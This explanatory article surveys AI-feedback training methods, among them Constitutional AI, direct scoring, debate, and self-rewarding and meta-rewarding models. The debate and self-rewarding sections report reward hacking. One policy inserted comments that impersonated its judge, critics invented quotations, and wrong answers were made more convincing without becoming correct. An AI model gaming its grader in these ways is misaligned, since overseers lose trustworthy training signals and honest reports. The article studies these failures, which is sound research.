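*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that a model does. People's mistakes differ from one annotator to the next, so a reward model trained on labels from many people averages out some of the errors. But a single model tends to repeat its mistake in the same situation, so collecting more of its labels doesn't average it out.

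AI feedback also makes it easier to change the question used to compare responses. Developers can edit the prompt and have the model relabel the same pairs, rather than collect new comparisons from human annotators.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used AI feedback to make Anthropic's chat models harmless without making them evasive, as human labels had done in the company's earlier work. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own responses to harmful prompts, and fine-tuned the policy on the rewritten versions. The feedback stage then went as follows:

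1. The fine-tuned policy wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A model had written about three-quarters of the prompts.
2. A separate language model read the conversation, the two responses and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One principle asked which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The probabilities that this model gave to answers A and B, rescaled to add up to one, became the label.
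4. A reward model learned from these labels and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
5. The policy trained against the reward model with reinforcement learning.

The labels in step 3 are soft, meaning that they can be any probability between 0 and 100%. If the label gives response A a probability p of being the better one, the Bradley-Terry loss for that pair is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(p / (1 − p)). A label of 70% gives a target lead of 0.85 points, while with a label of 100% the loss keeps falling as the lead grows. Soft labels worked much better than hard labels of 0 or 100%. When the labeller reasoned step by step first, its labels were nearly always close to 0 or 100%, so Bai and colleagues clamped them to between 40 and 60%, which capped the target lead at 0.41 points. Without clamping, the policies learned to give more extreme responses.

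Crowdworkers found policies trained with AI labels less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels. But these crowdworkers had been told to prefer responses that explain their objections over evasive ones, and the human labels were collected before that instruction was introduced. The result is therefore better evidence that AI labeling makes it quick to change the criteria than it is of the quality of AI labels.

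One test measured the accuracy of AI labelling on 438 hand-written comparisons. Larger models did better, and when the largest reasoned step by step, they came close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The comparisons were fixed, so the test doesn't show how accurate the labels remained on the policy's later responses.

Policies trained for too long could still overoptimise, becoming harsh towards users or adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, though they judged this only by reading responses.

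The reward model stayed fixed within each run. Bai and colleagues generated the response pairs with the same model they used to start reinforcement learning, so that the reward model's training data would resemble the policy's outputs, at least early on. They left refreshing the reward model with new AI labels to future work and noted that AI feedback could automate the whole refresh loop. Without that refresh, the reward model could improve only between runs, when a better labeller or better principles produced a new dataset.

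### Scoring the current policy directly

Lee and colleagues compared AI and human labels on Google's PaLM 2 models. People preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the supervised model 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. With human labels, the figures were 73% and 64%, and the differences between the two kinds of label were not statistically significant. AI labels did better on harmlessness, with 88% of responses harmless compared with 76% for human labels.

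The largest labeller agreed with human preferences on 78.0% of summary pairs, the middle one on 73.8% and the smallest on 62.7%. Lee and colleagues compared the top figure with the 73 to 77% agreement between people, but this comparison favours the model because they had kept only pairs on which the annotators were confident. They also showed each pair to the labeller in both orders and averaged the results, because the order of the responses influenced the labellers, especially small ones.

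Lee and colleagues then trained a policy on the smallest model's labels, and people preferred it to the supervised model 68% of the time. Agreement was 15 points lower with these labels, but the win rate was only three points lower, which was not a significant difference. In another test, which compared just two policies, better labels produced a clearly better policy. The evidence is thin, but it fits the benchmark studies, which found a weak link between a judge's accuracy and the results of training.

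Their other method drops the reward model. A language model reads each response during training and rates it from 1 to 10. The score is an average over all ten ratings, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, and is then rescaled to run from −1 to 1. For example, the model might give ratings of 7, 8 and 9 probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% for one response and 40%, 50% and 10% for another. The most likely rating is 8 for both, but the averages before rescaling are 8.1 and 7.7, so the score still reflects the judge's preference for the first response.

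For summaries, with the smallest model as judge, the policy trained with direct scoring beat the supervised model 74% of the time and the policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model loses information when it copies the labeller, and that it goes stale as the policy changes. Their experiment can't separate the two effects. In helpful dialogue, the judge was the same checkpoint as the starting policy, and people still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time.

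Direct scoring takes a lot of computing because the judge has to read every response the policy writes during training. When labelling pairs for a reward model, the labeller reads each pair only once, or twice if the order is swapped. Lee and colleagues used their smallest model for direct scoring to save computing, so keeping the scores fresh meant using a weaker judge.

Online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines fresh labels with DPO. As the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it, the current policy writes two responses at each training step, a language model picks the winner, and the policy trains on that pair at once. With w for the winner and l for the loser, the loss is

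−log σ(β × [log(π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − log(π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x))])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) and β controls how strongly the reference model holds the policy back. Ordinary DPO has the same loss, but its pairs come from a fixed dataset. "Each step" is often approximate. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), which builds on Lee's direct scoring, makes four updates from each batch of 512 responses, so by the last one the policy has already moved on a little.

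Both methods fix staleness, in that no reward model falls behind the policy, but the language model underneath is as frozen as ever.

### Graders in developers' reports

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using DeepSeek-V3's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. Taking a majority of six judgments raised the model's score on the original RewardBench from 87.0 to 89.6. Voting can reduce random errors, though not reliably, and it keeps any mistake that most of the votes share. Bai and colleagues saw a small gain from averaging five chains of reasoning, but Lee and colleagues found that averaging lowered the labels' agreement with human judgments.

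*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the Chinese developer MiniMax's report on its reasoning model, gives a more detailed account of changing a grader during training. According to the report, the generative reward model favoured long responses. MiniMax first tried to prevent this with more varied training data, adversarial examples and changes to the reward model's architecture, but these precautions and offline tests frequently failed to prevent length bias once reinforcement learning began. The company therefore monitored response length during training and recalibrated the reward model as soon as the policy started to exploit it.

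Under this schedule, a symptom triggers each refresh, whereas Meta's refreshes for its social chat models came about every six weeks. Waiting for a symptom can allow a faster reaction, but developers have to know which symptom to look for. Length is easy to count, but a policy that learns to sound more certain than it should would be much harder to catch this way. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 instead keeps training its critic alongside the policy.

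*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a research experiment with Anthropic's models, not how the company trains its products. Claude Haiku 4.5 is both the policy, which writes plans for alignment experiments, and the judge that routinely grades them. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 writes detailed feedback on some of the plans, which is used to refresh the judge. This written feedback can carry far more information than a single preference label. Training directly on Opus's scores is the upper limit for comparison, but would be too expensive in practice.

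### Judges that favour their own family

Bai, Lee and DeepSeek all used judges closely related to their policies. Such a judge may miss a mistake because it would have made the same one. It may also favour the policy's style because it shares that style, a tendency known as self-preference.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured self-preference on medical questions. Eight models each answered the questions and ranked all eight answers to each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, including some whose answers ranked among the weakest. Neither the order of the answers nor explicit knowledge of who wrote them explained the effect.

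*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge that writes better answers should prefer them, yet many older studies counted this preference as bias. Comparing verdicts on the same answer addresses this problem. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead subtracts a gold judgment from the score a judge gives its own response. The medical comparison still can't separate a judge that favors its own phrasing from one that rates the answer's medical claim as true.

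Self-preference is also less widespread than the medical result suggests. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality statistically and found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hardly any in two weaker Claude models. Llama 3 8B scored its own responses lower than their quality warranted. The GPT and Claude judges also tended to favour other models from their own families. This matters more for AI feedback than self-preference does, because the labeller is often a larger model from the same family as the policy.

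*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close to that arrangement, with large models judging story feedback written by smaller models from their own families. It compares the win rate each judge gives its own family with the average win rate the other judges give that family. The difference was +3.80% for Gemma, +2.63% for Llama and −2.78% for Qwen. With only three families and effects this small, a labeller's family alone probably predicts little.

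### Debate before a frozen judge

A frozen judge may also do better if something points out the flaws in what it reads. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

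In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward, r, was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, a second copy of the policy wrote a short critique of the solution, and the judge read both before voting. The critic's reward was 1 − r. The solver and critic shared weights and trained together.

An answer key served only to measure the judge. Kenton and colleagues defined reward hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the key:

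MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN right ones. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the answer key has an MCC of 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 74 of those along with 24 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 75%, but its MCC is only 0.08. Because the answers come from the current policy, MCC shows how well the judge grades what the policy is producing now.

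Without debate, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily and the policy's accuracy dropped from its peak. The policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a policy trained directly on the answer key. The two-point gain from debate is less certain than it looks, because it comes from four debate runs and three baseline runs, and the statistics treat repeated attempts at one problem as independent. Staying near the peak matters more in practice than the gain, because developers without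 an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Some of that stability may come from slower training, though, since debate used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver.

Debate also helped a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. A single critique then protected it less well, but when the solver could reply, the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the normal judge was with debate.

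The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had really skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and, when the judge was weakened, invented quotations. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the main runs capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. Even when Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions.

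A judge's live performance therefore depends partly on what it reads, and better information can preserve that performance without retraining the judge. However, the critics supplying the information had to keep changing, since frozen critics did no better than the baseline in preliminary runs. Debate is also well suited to mathematics, because a critic can point to a specific false step. On questions of taste or values, a frozen judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from one that is merely persuasive.

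## Self-rewarding training: one model writes and scores

Lee and colleagues tried using a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge. In self-rewarding training, the current policy is also the judge, so each update changes both. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They argued that human performance may limit a reward model trained on human preferences, and that a frozen reward model can't improve while the policy trains. A single model doing both jobs could escape these limits, but only if learning to write better responses also makes it a better judge.

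### One round of training

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model with no fine-tuning. They trained it both to write responses and to score them, with seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the responses.

The training data included 3,200 top-ranked human responses for answering and 1,630 evaluations for judging, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. Open Assistant has rankings but no justifications or scores, so a version of the model trained only on the answering data wrote them. Yuan and colleagues kept an evaluation only if the scores put the responses in the same order as the human ranking. They also removed some of the evaluations that gave a 4, the most common score.

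Fine-tuning on both sets produced the first model, M1. Each later round had five steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts in the style of the seed prompts.
2. The current model wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each response three times, and the average became its score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair, unless their scores were equal.
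5. DPO trained the model on these pairs, which produced the next model.

M1 labelled the 3,964 pairs that trained M2, and M2 labelled the 6,942 pairs that trained M3. Neither round added examples of judging. The rejected responses were essential. When Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned on 11,254 responses with a perfect score, the model did no better than one trained on the seed answers alone.

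The training still relied on two outside models. One wrote the prompts, and the other, Claude 2, compared the policy's responses every 200 steps to decide when to stop training. These checks may have ended a round before the policy could exploit its own scores very far, so the results don't show how self-rewarding training behaves without an outside check.

### The scoring prompt

Under the judging prompt, the model scores a response by adding up points. A response earns one point if it is relevant and a second if it covers a substantial part of the question. It earns a third for answering the basic question usefully, a fourth for being clear, direct and well organised, and a fifth for expert quality with nothing superfluous. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total.

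If a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, a response that only explains why wine stains carpet would get one point. One that says to blot the stain but not how to clean it would get two. A complete method surrounded by personal anecdotes would get three. Clear instructions would get four, and might get five if they also warned the user to test the cleaner on a hidden patch first.

Averaging three scores helps to separate responses that would otherwise tie, much as Lee and colleagues' probability-weighted ratings did.

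Yuan and colleagues also tried an older prompt that describes five levels of quality and asks the model to choose one. The model trained only on answers agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with the additive prompt and 26.6% with the older one. This 38.5-point difference is more than ten times the difference that the two later rounds of self-rewarding made.

Some researchers use the term "self-rewarding" for methods in which the model doesn't write a judgment. In the theoretical study *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), for example, the reward is the log-probability that the model gives to its own response.

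### What happened to the policy and the judge

The table shows Yuan and colleagues' results for the three models and the baseline trained only on answers. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's responses to those of GPT-4 Turbo. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

| | Answers only | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: AlpacaEval 2 win rate | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
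| Policy: average response length (characters) | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Policy: GSM8K accuracy | 50.7% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Judge: pairwise agreement with human rankings | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Judge: rank correlation with human rankings | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Judge: responses scored 5 that people ranked top | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |

The policy's win rate doubled, but its responses also became 2.3 times as long, and language-model judges tend to favour longer responses. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the higher win rate. They also compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and found that later models had a larger lead over the baseline. This is some reassurance, though the sample is small.

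Later reruns, including one in the work on meta-rewarding, control for length. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran the method for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B. The length-controlled win rate rose from 8.7% after fine-tuning to 13.3, 17.0, 17.5 and 19.9%, while responses became only 42% longer, so length can't be the whole explanation. In its best round, the method raised the win rate from 20.0 to 35.6% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 11.5 to 21.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the win rate rose only from 3.0 to 3.4%. A model may need to be fairly capable before its own scores are useful for training.

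The evidence that self-rewarding training improves the judge is weaker. The seed judging data, which Yuan and colleagues had filtered using human rankings, raised the judge's pairwise agreement by 13.6 points, while the two self-rewarding rounds together added 3.0. The test set had 541 examples, and if each counts as one independent comparison, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The gain in either round alone could easily be noise.

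The results look better on rank correlation, which rose by 0.026 with the judging data and by another 0.070 during self-rewarding. The difference might come from how each measure treats ties, which are common with scores out of 5, but Yuan and colleagues don't explain this. The share of top-scored responses that people also ranked top fell from 44.3% to 43.2% in the last round. The drop is small, but this measure is particularly relevant because training reinforces the top-scored response in each group.

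### Does better answering make a better judge?

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the judge improved because judging is itself an instruction-following task. As the model gets better at following instructions in general, it should also get better at following the scoring prompt. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't test it separately.

A side experiment that repeated the loop without the judging data gives some evidence on whether better answering improves judging. The model often broke the scoring format or gave nearly everything a 4. The first model yielded only 541 usable pairs, and the second yielded 429. If better answering strongly improved judging, one would expect the second model to yield more. The drop isn't conclusive, because the second model's responses may also have been closer in quality, which leads to more ties. The policy still improved over the baseline, but it fell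 further and further behind the version trained with judging data.

Research on other models suggests that answering and judging are related, but less closely than the hypothesis requires. *S2J* (2025) compares several generative judges and finds that the better problem-solvers also judge better. When given the correct answers, they all judged about equally well, which suggests that weaker problem-solving had caused the gap. But the judges also often misjudged answers to problems they could solve. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) finds no benchmark of general ability that consistently predicts how well a model judges safety.

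A correlation across models may only mean that strong models are better at most things, so *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also looked at individual questions, using 11 judges and 21 tasks. The judges did much better on questions they could answer themselves. This may be partly because the model being judged often got the same questions wrong as the judge, and the judges were bad at spotting wrong answers, accepting too many by 11 to 22 percentage points on average.

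To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation. Let G record whether the judge can answer the question, J whether its verdict is right, and A whether the answer it reads is right. If r(G,J) is the ordinary correlation between G and J, then the correlation with A held fixed is

(r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)) / √((1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²))

For example, if r(G,J) is 0.4, r(G,A) is 0.5 and r(J,A) is 0.6, the partial correlation is only 0.14, so most of the apparent link between answering and judging would come from the answers being judged. Lin and colleagues also found only a weak link in real data, but the correlation rose by 0.35 on average when the judge used its own answer as a reference. Yuan's prompt doesn't include this step, so the model could know the right answer without using it in its verdict.

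Yu, Sun and colleagues' *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) tests the converse of Yuan's hypothesis, whether training a model to judge improves its other abilities. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B in two stages. First it imitated 20,000 examples, mostly GPT-4o judgments that matched known labels. Then it wrote several judgments for each question where GPT-4o had been wrong or inconsistent, and DPO trained it to prefer the correct ones.

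The resulting judge scored 92.7 on the original RewardBench, compared with 87.0 for Qwen's own instruction-tuned model. The two were nearly equal on a set of general benchmarks, averaging 83.4 and 83.1. Yu and colleagues conclude that training on judgments improves general ability. But they don't report the base model's scores on those benchmarks, so it may already have had much of that ability. About a fifth of the training data was also ordinary chat rather than judgments. They leave the link between how well a model responds and how well it judges to future work.

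In Yuan's table, adding the judging data raised GSM8K accuracy from 50.7% to 60.3%, possibly because the data trained the model to write out its reasoning. This result points the same way, but it is only a small piece of evidence. It comes from one training run, and GPT-4's evaluations showed no difference between the two models in general chat.

### Judging responses that grow more alike

Even if the judge improved a little, Yuan's test can't show whether it kept up as the model's own responses changed. The 81.7% accuracy was measured on a fixed set of responses written by people. Nobody measured how well M2 ranked its own responses, although those rankings were used to train M3.

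Under the noise model from the first section, a rise in the judge's accuracy from 78.7% to 81.7% corresponds to a 12% reduction in its noise. By this rough estimate, live accuracy would have fallen if the quality differences among the policy's responses had shrunk by more than 12%.

Wang and colleagues measured something close to those differences in their rerun by having GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected responses in each round. The gap between the scores shrank ninefold over the four rounds. This could also happen if the judge became worse at choosing, but the model's internal representations of the two responses became more similar too, which suggests that the responses themselves were converging. The comparison with Yuan's judge is loose because the models differ, but a 12% improvement is far too small to offset a ninefold reduction.

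The training signal also weakens as the chosen and rejected responses become nearly identical, because the DPO gradients that raise the probability of one and lower the probability of the other largely cancel out.

Wang and colleagues try to keep the responses in each pair far apart. They use the initial model's worst response as the rejected one if it scores lower than the current model's worst. They then train a temporary next version of the model and use its best response as the chosen one if it scores higher than the current model's best. Two rounds of this used about as much compute as four ordinary rounds and raised the length-controlled win rate to 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for plain self-rewarding. The method makes the judge's task easier but does not make the judge more accurate.

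Another experiment replaced the model's own scores with those of AutoJ, a separate judge that stays frozen. AutoJ's 6-billion-parameter version worked about as well as self-judging, and its 13-billion-parameter version worked clearly better. For these models, the judge's quality seems to have mattered more than whether it changed along with the policy.

### Why mathematics gained little

In Yuan's experiments, self-rewarding did not improve performance on AlpacaEval's mathematics and logical reasoning questions, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between M1 and M3. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because the seed prompts contained few reasoning tasks, and they think the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

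The scoring prompt probably contributed. None of its five criteria explicitly covers whether the answer is correct, so a well-organised solution with an arithmetic mistake could get a high score.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that self-rewarding training can fail badly even when the judge is asked about correctness. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems in a format that left it almost no room to reason, so it got 21% right. Zhou then had the model judge its own answers without an answer key and trained it on the verdicts with DPO. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy had barely changed, at 20%. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead, the acceptance rate didn't inflate and accuracy rose slightly.

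This could have happened because the judge became more lenient or because the wrong answers became more convincing. To find out which, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original judge score wrong answers from before and after training. On a smaller sample, it accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones. The wrong answers had therefore become more convincing, and freezing the judge would not have solved the problem.

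The size of the gap depends on how many answers are wrong:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (share wrong × share of wrong answers accepted) − (share right × share of right answers rejected)

The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. The dramatic result therefore comes from a policy that was deliberately kept from reasoning first, and ordinary self-rewarding on easy problems is less prone to a large gap.

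When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted 1% of wrong answers, down from 72%. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding about self-reference. The method worked so well because the judge, which was allowed to reason, could solve about 93% of the problems the policy had got wrong. A model judging answers at the limit of its ability would not have this advantage.

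### Scoring individual steps

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted self-rewarding to mathematics by having the model compare single steps of a solution. In a test with GPT-4o as judge, GPT-4o's comparisons of steps agreed with people 88% of the time, while its scores for whole solutions agreed only 32% of the time. This is partly because a comparison has only two outcomes and a score has more, so comparisons are more likely to agree by chance, but the scores were also less consistent with each other.

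Their method builds a solution one step at a time:

1. The model writes six candidates for the next step.
2. It compares each candidate with the other five, given the problem and the steps so far. A candidate's score is its number of wins.
3. The best and worst candidates become a preference pair, and the best is added to the solution. If all six have the same score, the model goes back a step.
4. This continues until the solution is complete. DPO then trains the model on the pairs, treating the problem and the earlier steps as the prompt.

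The model needed considerable outside help to learn to judge steps. Zhang and colleagues first trained a separate reward model on PRM800K, a public set of labelled solution steps, and used it to find good and bad steps. OpenAI's o1 then wrote explained verdicts, and the researchers kept those that agreed with the reward model and didn't change when the steps swapped places. This left about 4,200 examples for training and 500 for testing. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* treats self-trained judges as a boundary case partly because many still depend on supervised starting data or on prompts and judging formats that people wrote.

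The next table gives the policy's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and the judge's accuracy on the 500 test pairs. M1 is the model after fine-tuning, and self-rewarding training produced the other three models.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B policy, whole solutions scored | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B policy, steps compared | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 7B judge of steps | 92.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 92.2 |
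| 72B policy, whole solutions scored | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| 72B policy, steps compared | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |
| 72B judge of steps | 95.6 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 95.6 |

Comparing steps worked better than scoring whole solutions for both model sizes, but the gains are less reliable than the averages suggest. Each benchmark counts equally in the average, and two of them, from the AIME and AMC competitions, have only 30 and 40 problems. About four-fifths of the 72B model's gain comes from solving eight more of these 70 problems. Its accuracy on MATH, a much larger benchmark, rose only from 75.6 to 76.6%. The 7B model's improvement is more convincing because its MATH accuracy rose from 69.5 to 73.3%.

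Zhang and colleagues say that judging ability dipped and then recovered as the models got better at mathematics, but the changes are too small to show much of a trend. The 7B judge ended slightly below its starting score, the 72B judge ended exactly at its starting score, and a change of half a point is two or three test pairs. The seed data had raised the judges from 57.2% and 73.4% to above 90%, and three rounds of self-rewarding then added nothing measurable. This is evidence that getting better at answering doesn't automatically make a model better at judging, though a judge that is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve on that test.

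On MATH, the 72B model's average number of steps per solution fell from 8.4 to 5.5, while each step became 58% longer, so total length hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues think the judge's preferences partly caused this shift to fewer, longer steps. A step that gets more done could easily win a comparison with a shorter one, even if its reasoning is no better.

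## Meta-rewarding: training the judge on judgments of its judgments

Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding rounds added no examples of judging, and their judge improved by only a few points. Several of the same researchers worked on *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; first posted in July 2024), which argues that the method's main weakness is that each round trains the model to write better responses but does nothing directly to improve its judging. If the judge doesn't improve, the policy soon stops improving too, or learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

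Meta-rewarding gives the model a third role as meta-judge, in which it evaluates its own judgments. The better and worse judgments form preference pairs for training the judge.

### One round of meta-rewarding

Wu and colleagues started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned it on Yuan's seed judging data. They ran four rounds with 5,000 of Yuan's prompts in each. A full round had seven steps:

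1. The current model wrote seven responses to each prompt.
2. It scored each response out of 5 eleven times, using Yuan's additive prompt, and the average became the response's score.
3. A high-scoring and a low-scoring response became a preference pair for the policy.
4. For each prompt, the response whose eleven scores varied most went on to the meta-judge.
5. The meta-judge compared the judgments of that response two at a time, in both orders. It saw the prompt, the response, the scoring criteria and both judgments, and said which judgment was more accurate.
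6. A rating based on these comparisons ranked the judgments, and the best and worst became a preference pair for the judge.
7. DPO trained the model on both sets of pairs.

Only the first two rounds included steps 4 to 6. The last two trained on pairs of responses alone.

Choosing the most disputed response makes sense, because eleven judgments that agree leave little to learn from. But the same model does the meta-judging, and it may be least reliable on the responses that are hard for it to score. The step also takes a lot of compute, since eleven judgments form 55 pairs and each prompt needs up to 110 comparisons to produce one training pair.

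Like Lee and colleagues, Wu and colleagues swap the order to offset position bias, and they also give less weight to wins from the favoured position. If F is the number of comparisons won by the judgment shown first and S the number won by the one shown second, then

weight of a win in first position = S / (F + S)

weight of a win in second position = F / (F + S)

The ratings are Elo scores, named after the system for ranking chess players. If B(m,n) is the total weight of judgment m's wins over judgment n, the ratings e are the numbers that maximise

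sum over all m and n of B(m,n) × log(1 / (1 + exp(e(n) − e(m))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, now applied to judgments.

Take the carpet question from the previous section, and a response that gives a complete cleaning method surrounded by personal anecdotes. The criteria put it at three points. Suppose the model has written three judgments of it instead of eleven. Judgment A gives it 3, B gives it 4 and C gives it 5. The meta-judge's six comparisons might come out like this:

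| Shown first | Shown second | Winner | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | 1/3 |
| B | A | A | 2/3 |
| A | C | A | 1/3 |
| C | A | C | 1/3 |
| B | C | B | 1/3 |
| C | B | B | 2/3 |

The judgment shown first won four times and the one shown second won twice, so a win in second position counts twice as much as a win in first position. A beats B and B beats C, each with a total weight of 1. The two comparisons between A and C cancel out, because the judgment shown first won both times. The best-fitting ratings are about 1.05 for A, 0 for B and −1.05 for C, so A becomes the preferred judgment and C the rejected one. DPO then makes the model more likely to give this response a 3 and less likely to give it a 5. This is an improvement only because the meta-judge was right about A, which the calculation does not check.

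### Length control

To keep responses from getting longer as they had in Yuan's experiment, Wu and colleagues changed how step 3 selects its pair. They treat all responses with scores near the top as equally good and choose the shortest. Among those with scores near the bottom, they reject the longest. A parameter ρ sets the width of both score ranges as a fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

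If the scores run from 3.8 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.4, the top group starts at 4.4 and the bottom group ends at 4.2. A short response scoring 4.5 would then be chosen over a long one scoring 4.8. When ρ is 0, the rule has no effect.

The rule kept responses from growing much longer, with the average rising only from 1,943 characters before the first round to 2,003 after the last. But Wu and colleagues had to raise ρ from 0 in the first round to 0.32 in the second and third and 0.4 in the fourth. With ρ at 0 in the last round, the average would have been 2,212 characters. Length control limits the effect of the judge's preference for long responses but does not remove the preference. The meta-judge preferred long judgments too, so the researchers also discarded pairs in which the preferred judgment was too long.

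### The policy improved more than the judge

For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran self-rewarding with length control, which uses the same setup without the training pairs for the judge. The table gives percentages for both methods. Win rates are length-controlled and come from AlpacaEval 2, and "start" is the model after fine-tuning on the judging data.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
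|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-rewarding policy: win rate | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 |
| Meta-rewarding judge: agreement with people | 63.20 | 57.73 | 66.64 | 63.35 | 62.96 |
| Meta-rewarding judge: agreement with GPT-4 on its own pairs | 61.66 | 60.06 | 61.57 | 63.43 | 64.50 |
| Self-rewarding policy: win rate | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |
| Self-rewarding judge: agreement with people | 63.20 | 63.04 | 64.14 | 60.23 | 61.48 |
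| Self-rewarding judge: agreement with GPT-4 on its own pairs | 61.66 | 55.17 | 54.89 | 61.13 | 64.44 |

Both policies improved a lot, and the one with judge training finished four points ahead on AlpacaEval. It led by only 0.6 points after the third round, and most of its final lead appeared in the fourth, when neither method was training the judge. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 39% has a standard error of up to 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without, with 95% confidence intervals of about two points either way, and self-rewarding had been slightly ahead a round earlier. The extra gain from training the judge is probably real, but it's not well established.

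The two runs also used different length settings. The self-rewarding run used ρ = 0 for the first three rounds and 0.1 in the last. This difference doesn't seem to explain the gap, because rerunning the last round with ρ = 0.3 gave 35.83%, hardly more than before.

External judges gave mixed results. Training with scores from Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, produced a win rate of 24.63% in the first round, compared with 27.85% when the model scored its own responses, perhaps because Starling favoured long responses. But SPPO, a similar iterative method, reached 38.77% from the same Llama model with a reward model trained on human and GPT-4 data. A model that judges itself can therefore match one trained with a good external judge, at least on a benchmark where GPT-4 picks the winners.

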